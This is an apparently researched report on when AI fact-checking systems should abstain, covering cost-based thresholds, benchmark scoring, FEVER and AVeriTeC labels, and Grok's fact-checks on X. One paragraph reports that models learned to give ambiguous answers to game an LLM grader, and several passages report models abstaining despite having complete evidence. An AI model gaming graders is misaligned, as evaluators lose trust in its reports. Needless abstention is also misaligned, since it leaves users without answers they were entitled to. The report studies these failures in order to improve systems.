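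This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t), which equals 1/(1 − t). Using these losses as A and W gives a threshold of 1 − (1 − t), or t. Penalties for wrong answers are also familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is that testers should state the penalty in the question, and do so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on. With a stated penalty, the same model can answer at low confidence when an error is harmless, such as a wrong guess at an acronym, and only at high confidence when an error is dangerous, such as a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

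### What has happened to the proposal

The 2026 version tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer competing on accuracy alone would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models tested at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

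Test designers have only partly adopted the idea. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that four well-known benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. Two of them offer four choices per question, so random guessing earns 25%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, does penalise wrong answers. It is now part of a widely used index of model ability, but avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't know counts for only 5% of that index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

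The test's main score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads in December 2026 with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% were wrong. If each wrong answer lost nine points instead, the same answers would score about −29. The model might have answered fewer questions had it known of that penalty, but a top score on this test doesn't show that a model is cautious enough for verdicts where an error is ten times as bad as an abstention.

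Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. In an earlier attempt, researchers put the threshold in the question and set the penalty for wrong answers to match, but the model's error rate hardly changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a common training method that rescales the scores within each group of answers to the same question. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, rescaling removes the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9, so the model can't learn from that difference.

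He and colleagues dropped this rescaling and adjusted the rewards so that very large penalties would not destabilise training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its average accuracy when it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Its accuracy met every target on two mathematics tests but fell an average of 38 points short on SimpleQA. Checking a claim from memory is more like SimpleQA than like mathematics, so a chatbot without a search tool may well miss its stated threshold when checking claims, where meeting it matters most.

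Rewards for abstaining can work without a stated target. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But models can learn to evade the penalty for wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) describes models that learned to give ambiguous answers when another language model did all the grading. The grader could count such an answer as right if it contained the correct fact and as an honest expression of doubt if it did not. In fact-checking, "there may be some truth to this" could exploit a grader in the same way, so a grader should accept only a clear verdict or an explicit abstention.

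### Base rates and fact-checkers' archives

The probability that a verdict is right also depends on how many of the claims a system receives are false. Suppose a checker is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims. If 600 of 900 claims are false, it correctly calls 540 of them "false" and wrongly calls 30 of the 300 true claims "false", so 540 of its 570 "false" verdicts are right, or about 95%. If only 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it calls 90 of them "false", along with 90 of the 900 true claims, so only half of its "false" verdicts are right.

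| Share of claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are right | "True" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 95% | 82% |
| Half | 90% | 90% |
| One in ten | 50% | 99% |

The checker's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so a test that reports only this figure would miss the problem. When two thirds of claims are false, a checker with a 90% threshold could publish only its "false" verdicts. When one in ten is false, it should publish only its "true" verdicts.

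A system tuned on fact-checkers' archives can call too many claims false, because fact-checkers look for suspicious claims and FactCheck.org drops statements that turn out to be accurate. Chatbot users also ask about ordinary claims, such as whether a shop opens on Sundays or a film won an award, and most of these may be true. If two thirds of the claims in an archive are false, a system could score 67% on it by always answering "false", but it would score 10% on questions where one claim in ten is false. Developers therefore need to measure the mix of true and false claims that users ask about, for example from the posts that people ask Grok to check on X.

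Developers can correct the system's confidence if they know the share of false claims both in the archive and among users' questions. In the archive above, the odds that a "false" verdict is right are 540 to 30, or 18 to 1. The odds that a claim is false are 2 to 1 in the archive but 1 to 9 among the ordinary questions, which is 18 times lower. Dividing 18 to 1 by 18 gives even odds, the same 50% as in the table. This correction assumes that the system judges both sets of claims equally well. That may be too pessimistic, because the true claims in an archive often looked doubtful enough for someone to investigate, and everyday true claims may be easier to judge. A test on a sample of real users' questions would show whether they are.

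### A million answers and one repeated mistake

A system that gives a million verdicts and is wrong on 2% of them produces 20,000 wrong verdicts. An organisation that publishes 16 checks a month, the average in Singer's survey, would publish about four wrong ones a year at the same error rate. The larger number doesn't change the threshold by itself, because handling more questions multiplies the harm from abstentions as well as the harm from errors, and the ratio of A to W stays the same.

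Scale matters more when everyone receives the same error. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask about the same 1,000 claims, and that 5% of the million answers, or 50,000, are wrong whether they come from newsrooms or a model. If the people are spread evenly over 100 newsrooms that make their mistakes independently, about five newsrooms will be wrong on any given claim, and they will mislead about 50 of the 1,000 people. If everyone asks one model that always gives the same answer, it will be right about 950 claims and mislead all 1,000 people about the other 50.

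The harm can still differ a lot. If the claim is that a polling station has closed, misleading 5% of the voters who ask is bad, but misleading all of them could change the election result. With separate newsrooms, readers can also catch an error by checking a second one, since the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. Asking the same model again doesn't help if it repeats its answer, and a friend who consulted the same model will seem to confirm the error.

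Real cases lie between these extremes. Newsrooms share sources and read one another's work, so their errors are not fully independent, while a chatbot's answers can change with the wording of a question. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, answering twice and comparing the answers, relies on such variation. It can catch a guess that changes between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time, for example because its sources share an error.

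A developer who finds a shared mistake can correct all later answers at once, which is a good reason to have people review the claims that users ask about most. If 500,000 out of a million questions were about the same 1,000 claims, reviewing those claims would cover half of the answers. A developer could also set a higher W for them. Doubling W from 10 to 20 while A stays at 1 raises the threshold from 90% to 95%. But abstaining on a popular claim also leaves everyone who asks about it without an answer, so A may need to rise too.

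### Where the rule stops working

The cost rule assumes that a claim has a definite meaning and a true answer, and that the system has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. When a claim is vague, the rule can lead a system to abstain even though it has all the facts. For example, if a system can't determine which country the earlier drinking-age claim refers to, a single verdict has about a 50% chance of being right. Under the rule, the system should then abstain, although it could give a separate answer for each country. The rule doesn't include this option, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple.

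*I-CALM* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as asked from questions that have a verifiable answer the model lacks. More searching may help with the second kind. If the question is unclear, asking what the user meant is usually better.

Value disputes are different because no amount of evidence can give the probability that "the minister's cuts were cruel" is true. A model might still report 60% confidence, but that figure may only reflect how people in its training text talk about spending cuts. Comparing it with a threshold would be a mistake. The system can still check the factual part of the claim, such as how many people lost benefits.

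Even for a clear factual claim, the rule depends on reliable probabilities. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for cases where the true probabilities are known. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, its verdicts have an average loss of 2 when W = 10, which is four times what the developer expected and twice the loss from abstaining. Some models also report confidence too coarsely to be useful. He et al. found that one model trained to state its confidence did so only in steps of ten percentage points, so a developer could not have set a 95% threshold for it.

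The probabilities don't have to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A developer can therefore focus on checking verdicts where the model's stated confidence is just above the threshold, and require a higher stated confidence if too few of them are right.

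Calibrated confidence figures alone don't make a model useful. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Its users, particularly those who ignore the confidence figures, would be better off without its answers.

### When silence leaves a falsehood standing

A strong objection to abstaining is that it leaves falsehoods unanswered. People spread rumours without being 90% confident in them, so a checker who waits for that much confidence may let them go unchallenged. Michael Dobbs's complaint about timid journalism could apply to a chatbot too. Abstaining may also lead users to look elsewhere, and Aslett and colleagues found that searching online made people more likely to believe false articles.

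The cost A can represent all of this. If silence about a dangerous health rumour costs 4 instead of 1, and a wrong verdict still costs 10, the threshold falls from 90% to 60%. But a single value of A is too crude here, because silence does more harm when the rumour is false than when it is true. Suppose that abstaining costs 3 if the claim is false and 1 if it is true, and that wrongly calling it false costs 10. If f is the probability that the claim is false, the checker should say "false" rather than abstain when

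10 × (1 − f) < 3 × f + 1 × (1 − f)

This simplifies to 9 × (1 − f) < 3 × f, or f > 75%. If the penalty for abstaining were 1 in both cases, the threshold would be 90%. The objection is therefore a good reason to accept more risk of error on harmful rumours, but it doesn't make any particular rumour more likely to be false. A checker who is 80% sure that a claim is false can call it "probably false" and give the reasons.

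How an AI abstains also affects how much harm the abstention does. A bare refusal does nothing to weaken the rumour, but a reply that no hospital has reported such a case gives the user a reason to doubt it. A developer who improves these replies lowers A, and can then justify a higher threshold for giving a verdict.

Someone still has to choose A and W, and the people affected may disagree about them. In the bribery example, an honest minister loses most from a wrong "true" but also suffers from "unproven", while a truthful whistleblower loses most from a wrong "false". The user who asked may lose little either way, so a developer who sets A and W only by what users want will neglect the interests of the people the claim is about.

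## Benchmark tests of whether models recognise weak or conflicting evidence

A developer who has chosen values for A and W still needs a model that can tell weak evidence from strong. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are sets of claims that people have labelled. Several benchmarks have labels for claims that the evidence does not settle, and models have mostly done badly on them. These results are only partly due to the models' limitations, because some scoring rules discourage abstaining and some of the labels are open to dispute.

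### How FEVER and AVeriTeC label unsettled claims

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", using the last label when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim. About a quarter of the training claims are labelled "not enough info". The share is exactly a third in the test set because the researchers gave the three labels equal shares of it.

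Annotators had to set aside their own knowledge and err on the side of caution. Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but they were instructed to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", since a person can hold two citizenships. They were also advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. When experts with no time limit later searched the whole of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, they found that the ordinary annotators had identified 72% of the relevant sentences. Some claims labelled "not enough info" may therefore have an answer on a page the annotators did not open.

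AVeriTeC uses real claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first 4,568 claims came from checks by 50 fact-checking organisations. AVeriTeC has two labels for unsettled claims, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", while FEVER has only one.

Annotators choose the labels instead of using the fact-checkers' own ratings. One annotator takes the claim from the published article and adds any missing context. A second writes questions and answers about it, using the article and the web, and picks a label. A third sees only the claim with those questions and answers, and also picks a label. If the two labels match, the claim goes into the dataset. If they differ, two more people repeat the last two steps, and the organisers discard the claim if the new labels also differ. This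 is a good check that the written evidence justifies the label, but it also removes claims on which careful readers disagree twice, which are probably among the hardest for an AI system.

One example of the "conflicting" label is a claim by Morgan Griffith, a US congressman, in November 2020 that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017, but an estimate for 2018 put carbon dioxide emissions up 3.4%. The two figures are compatible. Griffith was right about one period but left out the rise that followed, so a chatbot could report both. The same label also covers claims on which credible sources disagree, and for those a chatbot would have to report that the matter is unresolved.

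Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, give the share of each label in every set of claims so far:

| Set of claims | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting or cherrypicked | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 2023 | 27.6% | 56.8% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Development, 2023 | 24.4% | 61.0% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Test, 2023 | 25.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
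| Test, 2024 | 17.3% | 66.5% | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Test, 2025 | 22.2% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

In the 2025 test, the two rare labels together cover 5.9% of claims. Fact-checkers often drop claims they cannot settle, so a dataset built from their articles probably understates how many such claims people bring to a chatbot.

### Why teams stopped predicting the rare labels

FEVER's scoring made abstention easy. A system earned credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returned the right sentences from Wikipedia, while "not enough info" required no evidence. A program that gave this label to every test claim would have scored 33.3%, more than the 31.9% scored by the best system in the original paper.

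AVeriTeC's scoring has the opposite effect. A system earns a point only when its label is right and its evidence is good enough, so a wrong verdict scores the same as a needless abstention, as in the tests that reward guessing. An uncertain system therefore has the best chance of earning the point if it answers "refuted", by far the most common label.

*Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes the Papelo team's system for the 2024 shared task, a contest in which research teams run their systems on the same hidden claims. The system asks a question about the claim, searches Google, has the language model GPT-4o answer from the best page, and asks follow-up questions until it can decide. On 200 development claims, it chose the right label 41.5% of the time when it could use all four labels and 75.0% of the time when it could use only "supported" and "refuted". Malon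 concluded that guessing one of the common labels was always better, and the team finished fifth of 21.

GPT-4o got 150 claims right with two labels and 83 with four, even though the two-label version was bound to fail on every unsettled claim. With four labels, it must therefore have misjudged at least 67 more of the claims that annotators had marked "supported" or "refuted". It presumably gave most of these a rare label, and so abstained far too often. Dropping the rare labels was a sensible way to raise the score, but a chatbot built like this would give a firm verdict on every claim, including the one in seven that the annotators considered unsettled or selective. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may well handle four labels better.

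The results were no better in 2025. Akhtar and colleagues report that none of the seven teams scored above 0.1 on either rare label, "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". The average scores were 0.03 and 0.02 respectively, compared with 0.28 for "refuted" and 0.22 for "supported". Some teams had left out the rare labels.

Scores were low on every label because a system also had to find more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a system recognised only one unsettled claim in ten. The test had only 17 "conflicting" claims, and the best score on that label, 0.06, amounts to about one claim. The contest rules limited teams to open models that could run on a single graphics card and answer within a minute on average, which excluded the strongest models of the time.

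A smaller exercise in the same paper is fairer and more informative, because it judges each system on the evidence it actually had. Members of the teams and two volunteers read the evidence that the systems had retrieved in about 200 cases and chose their own labels. Where they found the evidence insufficient, the systems had given the same label only 24% of the time and had answered "supported" or "refuted" 70% of the time. Where they found it conflicting or selective, the systems had given the same label 6% of the time.

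One team, EFC, tried to save time by predicting the two rare labels from a numerical measure of text similarity instead of a language model, and scored zero on both. Similarity can show that a page is on the right subject, but an article about the minister's road contracts could closely resemble the bribery claim without showing whether it is true.

A poor search can also make evidence look insufficient. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six of 20 sampled claims. Searching with annotators' questions found it for 16, and a long list of queries, some based on the annotators' answers, found it for 19. A system that searched only for the claim itself and then reported a lack of evidence would have been wrong about most of these claims.

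### Abstaining with the evidence in hand

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system would still abstain when its search had succeeded. They used 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. The judging model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, small enough to run on the researchers' own computers. In the first experiment, the system searched small collections that held only passages the annotators had used. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

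The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a true or false verdict, but an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information". The researchers had written these rules to block any verdict that the system could not tie to a passage.

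One of the 18 was the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's reasoning treated the claim as refuted, and it marked the passage as refuting the claim, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". A reader would have concluded that the answer could not be found, although the system had found the relevant sentence and interpreted it correctly.

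The same mistake occurred in five of the 18 cases. The rule correctly flagged each one, but abstaining was a poor remedy, because a verdict based on how the model had marked the passages would have been right in all five. A developer who compares a model's reasons with its verdict, as the Polish team does with its list of arguments, should therefore have the system try again before it abstains.

In ten of the 18 cases, a rule removed a correct verdict. The most harmful rule was meant for claims about what somebody said, and a list of reporting words triggered it. The word "declared" triggered it for a claim that Milwaukee County had declared its first coronavirus case by a certain date. The word "states" triggered it for a claim about how much revenue goes to states in Nigeria, although "states" is a noun there. Across all 293 claims, this rule removed ten verdicts, seven of them correct,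 while the rule for contradictory evidence removed five, all of them wrong. On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules together cut the number of correct answers from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by always answering "refuted".

The harm was not visible in the final scores, which made the model look too cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues found it only because they had saved each verdict before and after the rules ran. Any developer who adds such a safeguard can do the same.

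The 15 cases where the model abstained are more debatable. One passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and annotators took this to refute the claim that it is a horror film, but the model abstained. A film can belong to both genres, so the model was right to abstain by the reasoning that FEVER's guidance applied to Shakira. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's stated reason for abstaining was that the passages did not discuss the event itself. Most fact-checkers would call such a claim false. In another four, the model failed to take a further step, such as dividing one figure by another to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues had Claude suggest these categories, and nobody has independently validated them.

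Larger models did not abstain less. In a separate test, ten open models received the same evidence for all 293 claims. They withheld a verdict on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model withheld the fewest verdicts (17), while a 122-billion-parameter model from the same family withheld 28. At least seven of the ten models abstained on the same 26 claims, which suggests that there are problems with the evidence or labels for those claims as well as with the models. The researchers did not check whether the evidence in this test was complete.

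The error reversed when the system searched all of Wikipedia, about 21 million passages. Of 65 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims labelled "not enough info", it had correctly abstained on 49 with the small collections. With the full encyclopedia it abstained on only 14, and nearly all of the errors were firm verdicts. Abstaining had been easy with the small collections because they held nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims. In the full encyclopedia, the system could find a page about the right person or film, and the model then treated related material as proof. Chatbots that search the web face the same problem. Some of the new verdicts may have been right, since FEVER's annotators had little time, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not check them.

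The researchers also tried an agent that chose its own searches and used about nine times as many model calls. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it correctly abstained on 90 of the 238 labelled "not enough info", compared with 67 for a single search. But it got fewer of the other claims right, and its overall score was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The system was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the single-search test with the small collections, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims, although it received the same input for each claim as in the first run. Answering twice and comparing the answers would flag cases like these.

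### Two systems designed to abstain

The systems in the shared tasks treated abstention as one more label. Two projects from 2026 were instead designed mainly for abstention, but their results are weaker than their headline figures suggest.

Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 a web search, two academic search tools and the ability to run code. It could answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". Yang tested it on 95 claims, along with simpler systems that used the same model but had to choose true or false. The last two columns follow from the reported percentages:

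| System | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong verdicts | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's selective system | 93.7% | 97.8% | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 with web search | 100% | 97.9% | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 100% | 96.8% | 3 | 0 |

The selective system had a selective accuracy of 97.8%, but it made two mistakes, the same number as the plain search, which always answered. Under the earlier cost rule, the selective system loses 2W + 6A and the plain search loses 2W, so the plain search is better whatever values the developer chooses. Yang defends the abstentions as a safety measure because five of the six claims rested on web pages, news or forums, but so did most of the claims the system answered.

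Abstaining also could not have helped much on this test. All 95 claims were labelled true or false, and GPT-5.4 got 97% of them right from memory. Because there were few errors to avoid and no unsettled claims to recognise, these results can't show whether the system would abstain when it should on harder claims.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) used harder scientific questions. Their system splits a claim into conditions, and a small model compares each one with the evidence. The system calculates its confidence from those comparisons and withholds the answers with the lowest confidence. The researchers report that abstaining greatly reduced errors for all six language models they tested, including GPT-5.2.

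Their figures for PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", do not support this. With GPT-5.2, 65% of the answers were wrong when the system answered every question. When it withheld the fifth of its answers with the lowest confidence, 65.6% of the rest were wrong. With Flan-T5, a much smaller and older model, the error rate rose from 44% to 46.3%. Withholding answers at random would have worked about as well.

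The way the system calculates confidence may be part of the reason. On PubMedQA, it answers "yes" if the evidence supports one essential condition and contradicts none, and it takes its confidence from whichever condition has the clearest evidence. If someone asks whether the minister met the road builder and took a bribe from him, a news report of the meeting could produce a confident "yes" without any evidence of the bribe. A claim with several parts is only as well supported as its weakest part, so it would be safer to use the lowest confidence of any part.

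The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, look better, but they can't show whether the system abstains when it should. Errors fell from about 60% to 51% when the system withheld a fifth of its answers. However, when Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system answered "not enough information" every time and scored 100%. Every claim in the test must therefore have had that label, so any system that always abstained would have got a perfect score.

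### What silence in the evidence means

A model often has to judge a claim that its sources don't mention. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then had another model compare claims from a sample of the articles with Wikipedia and other reference sites. Their strict rule was to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence didn't mention it. For example, the claim that a school was founded in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives the date as 1850, but the evidence is insufficient if it gives only the school's location and courses.

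In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. A strict burden-of-proof rule would count both of the last two groups as false, which would raise the apparent rate of falsehood more than 25-fold, to nearly 32%.

Neither figure is the model's real error rate. The 32% includes true statements that Wikipedia omits, and the 1.2% is a minimum because some of the unverifiable claims may be wrong. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the large unverifiable share to gaps in the sources, not to falsehoods. That share did grow as the subjects became more obscure, from 4% close to the starting article to 43% six links away, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or below. But a model may also invent more about obscure subjects, and checking its claims against a reference work that lacks the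 details would not reveal this.

Even with an explicit rule, the small judging model, GPT-4.1-nano, sometimes labelled a claim "refuted" when the evidence did not mention it. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 for each label, and thought only 24 of the claims were refuted, compared with the model's 33. The software automatically corrected a few verdicts where the model had answered "refuted" but explained that the evidence did not mention the point.

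The burden-of-proof rule treats an unsupported claim as the speaker's failure, whereas the LLMpedia rule considers only what the documents establish. The LLMpedia rule has an advantage for a chatbot because, if the documents don't show whether a minister took a bribe, the answer is "insufficient" both to a user who asks if he did and to one who asks if he didn't.

But "never" is too strong. The LLMpedia rule would have left the rumour about Ukraine's list of bribed politicians as "insufficient", even though the lack of news reports was evidence against it. The rule works better for an encyclopedia, which leaves out most facts about most subjects, than for a news search about an event that would have made the front page.

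For another benchmark, described in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) told annotators to count silence as evidence for claims that something has not happened. For example, the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024 counts as "supported" if none of the pages mentions such an announcement. This is reasonable for a public announcement, which news sites would report. But under the same instruction, "the minister has not taken a bribe" would count as "supported" if at most ten web pages were checked and none mentioned a bribe. A better rule would be based on whether the event would have left a trace in the places searched, however the claim is phrased.

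### Checking claims from chatbots' own answers

Niwa and colleagues built their benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, by asking eleven language models about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and splitting the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators then compared each claim with up to ten pages from approved websites.

The researchers labelled 29.2% of the claims "not enough info", compared with 4% to 12% in the AVeriTeC claim sets. The label rarely resulted from an empty search, since all but two claims had at least one page to read. The researchers also gave precedence to any annotator who found evidence for or against a claim, even if the other two found none, which lowered the share labelled "not enough info". A wider search would have settled some of these claims. Even so, the difference suggests that unsettled claims are much more common in chatbots' answers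 than in published fact-checks.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four Japanese open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, macro-F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of claims deserving the label that the model correctly identifies. It then averages the results across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A system that never answered "not enough info" would score much lower for it, unlike in AVeriTeC.

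| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.549 | 0.600 | 0.444 to 0.490 |
| The claim and the passage annotators quoted | 0.770 | 0.753 | 0.691 to 0.752 |
| The claim and a long extract from that page | 0.701 | 0.718 | 0.569 to 0.670 |
| The claim and extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.458 to 0.624 |

Every model did better with good evidence, and when given the right passage, the small models nearly matched the two commercial ones. The gap widened when the models had to pick out the relevant page themselves, which is closer to what a chatbot does after a web search. A test that supplies only the deciding passage would therefore make a small model look safer than it is.

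The small models' verdicts also changed easily with context. When the prompt included the original question and the full answer from which the claim came, one model's share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt instructed it to judge the claim alone. The model seems to have treated the rest of the answer as independent evidence, which it was not. In the same comparison, GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's hardly changed. A developer can reduce this risk by resolving any pronouns in the claim and then removing the rest of the answer before the check.

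Overall scores can also hide errors that matter to the user. About a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, while most of the others gave supporting detail. With the long extract, Sonnet 5 correctly judged about 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the supporting details. A wrong verdict on a direct answer does more harm, so a developer might set a higher threshold for giving a verdict on those claims.

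Niwa and colleagues do not report a separate score for "not enough info", so their results do not show how often GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 5 recognised weak evidence. Yang's test of GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies, included no unsettled claims. The clearest evidence that models mistake missing evidence for proof, or the reverse, comes from GPT-4o and from open models with at most 122 billion parameters. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on AA-Omniscience. A developer who wants to use a model of that strength for fact-checking would have to test it on many unsettled claims and score each reason to abstain separately.

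## Grok and Community Notes: what happens on X

Users on X choose which claims to ask about, whereas researchers choose the claims in benchmark tests. Grok, the platform's chatbot, answers most people who tag it under a post, so it risks giving a verdict that the evidence doesn't support. Community Notes, by contrast, shows a note under a post only if volunteer raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which risks leaving a false post without a note.

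### Who asks Grok, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and to Perplexity, another chatbot with an account there. The latest version, from September 2026, covers 1,555,275 requests made between February and September 2025. In an earlier version, such requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People mostly asked about politics, economics and current events. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which both bots were also more likely to rate as inaccurate.

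Checking claims is only one use of Grok. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and classed 17.8% of the prompts as requests to verify something. Another 36.6% asked for general information, and many of the rest were debates or jokes. About three quarters of the users prompted Grok only once.

Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, and the typical reply got no likes or reposts. So although the replies are public, a wrong one misleads mainly the person who asked, whereas a wrong Community Note can mislead everyone who sees the post.

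### What Grok answered

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, studied a later and narrower set of requests. They took a random 10% of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", a sample of 47,899 queries. They dropped queries about posts that had since disappeared and about posts that were themselves replies, because Community Notes contributors rarely write about replies. This left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of the queries.

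A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted each of Grok's answers into one of four categories: true, false, mixed or declined. When several people had asked about the same post, the researchers used Grok's first true or false answer. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false. It gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%.

Grok's coverage could be anywhere from 78% to 98%, depending on how many of its mixed answers were verdicts. The coding instructions label both verdicts of "partly true" and non-committal answers as mixed, but only the verdicts count towards coverage.

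Two people also coded 100 of the replies. They agreed on 84% across all four categories, and on 99% of those that both read as true or false. Each agreed with Claude on 74%. Claude found one refusal among the 100 replies, while the two people found seven and six. The 2.1% figure for refusals is therefore probably too low, although 100 replies are too few to correct it. Users may also be unsure whether Grok gave them a verdict, since even careful coders sometimes disagreed about it.

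Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. It named or linked a source in 30.4% of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and offered no evidence in 9.8%. In most cases, users who wanted to check an answer would therefore have had to search for sources themselves.

### Why a Grok verdict is not ground truth

The human coders checked whether Claude had read Grok's answers correctly, not whether Grok was right. Renault and colleagues tested Grok's accuracy by hiring professional fact-checkers to rate some of the same posts. In an earlier version of the paper, based on 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The latest version uses 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that in this version Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time,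 and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The newer figures are the better guide because they are based on more posts, and they reduce the gap between Grok's agreement with fact-checkers and the fact-checkers' agreement with one another from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

Grok thus matched a professional about as often as two professionals matched each other. That is a respectable result, but the professionals disagreed on about four in ten ratings when choosing between "true", "false" and "uncertain", much as hired fact-checkers have in other studies. Every mismatch also counts equally in these percentages, although calling an uncertain claim "false" is usually a smaller error than calling a false claim "true".

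Grok and Perplexity often give different answers about the same post. In the earlier version of the paper, they agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%. One of the bots must have been wrong on most of the posts where they gave opposite verdicts, and a user who asked only one would not have known that the other disagreed.

Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge 600 of the queried posts without seeing Grok's answers. When it reached a true or false judgement, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are high partly because they exclude posts that Perplexity couldn't settle. Two models that search the same web can also make the same mistake.

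The posts left out are the most relevant to abstention. Grok gave a firm verdict on 400 of the 600 posts, but Perplexity could not settle 43 of those because it found either no checkable claim or too little evidence. So Grok may have been too firm on roughly one in ten of those 400 posts. Perplexity was at a disadvantage, however, because it was told when a post had an image or video but did not see it.

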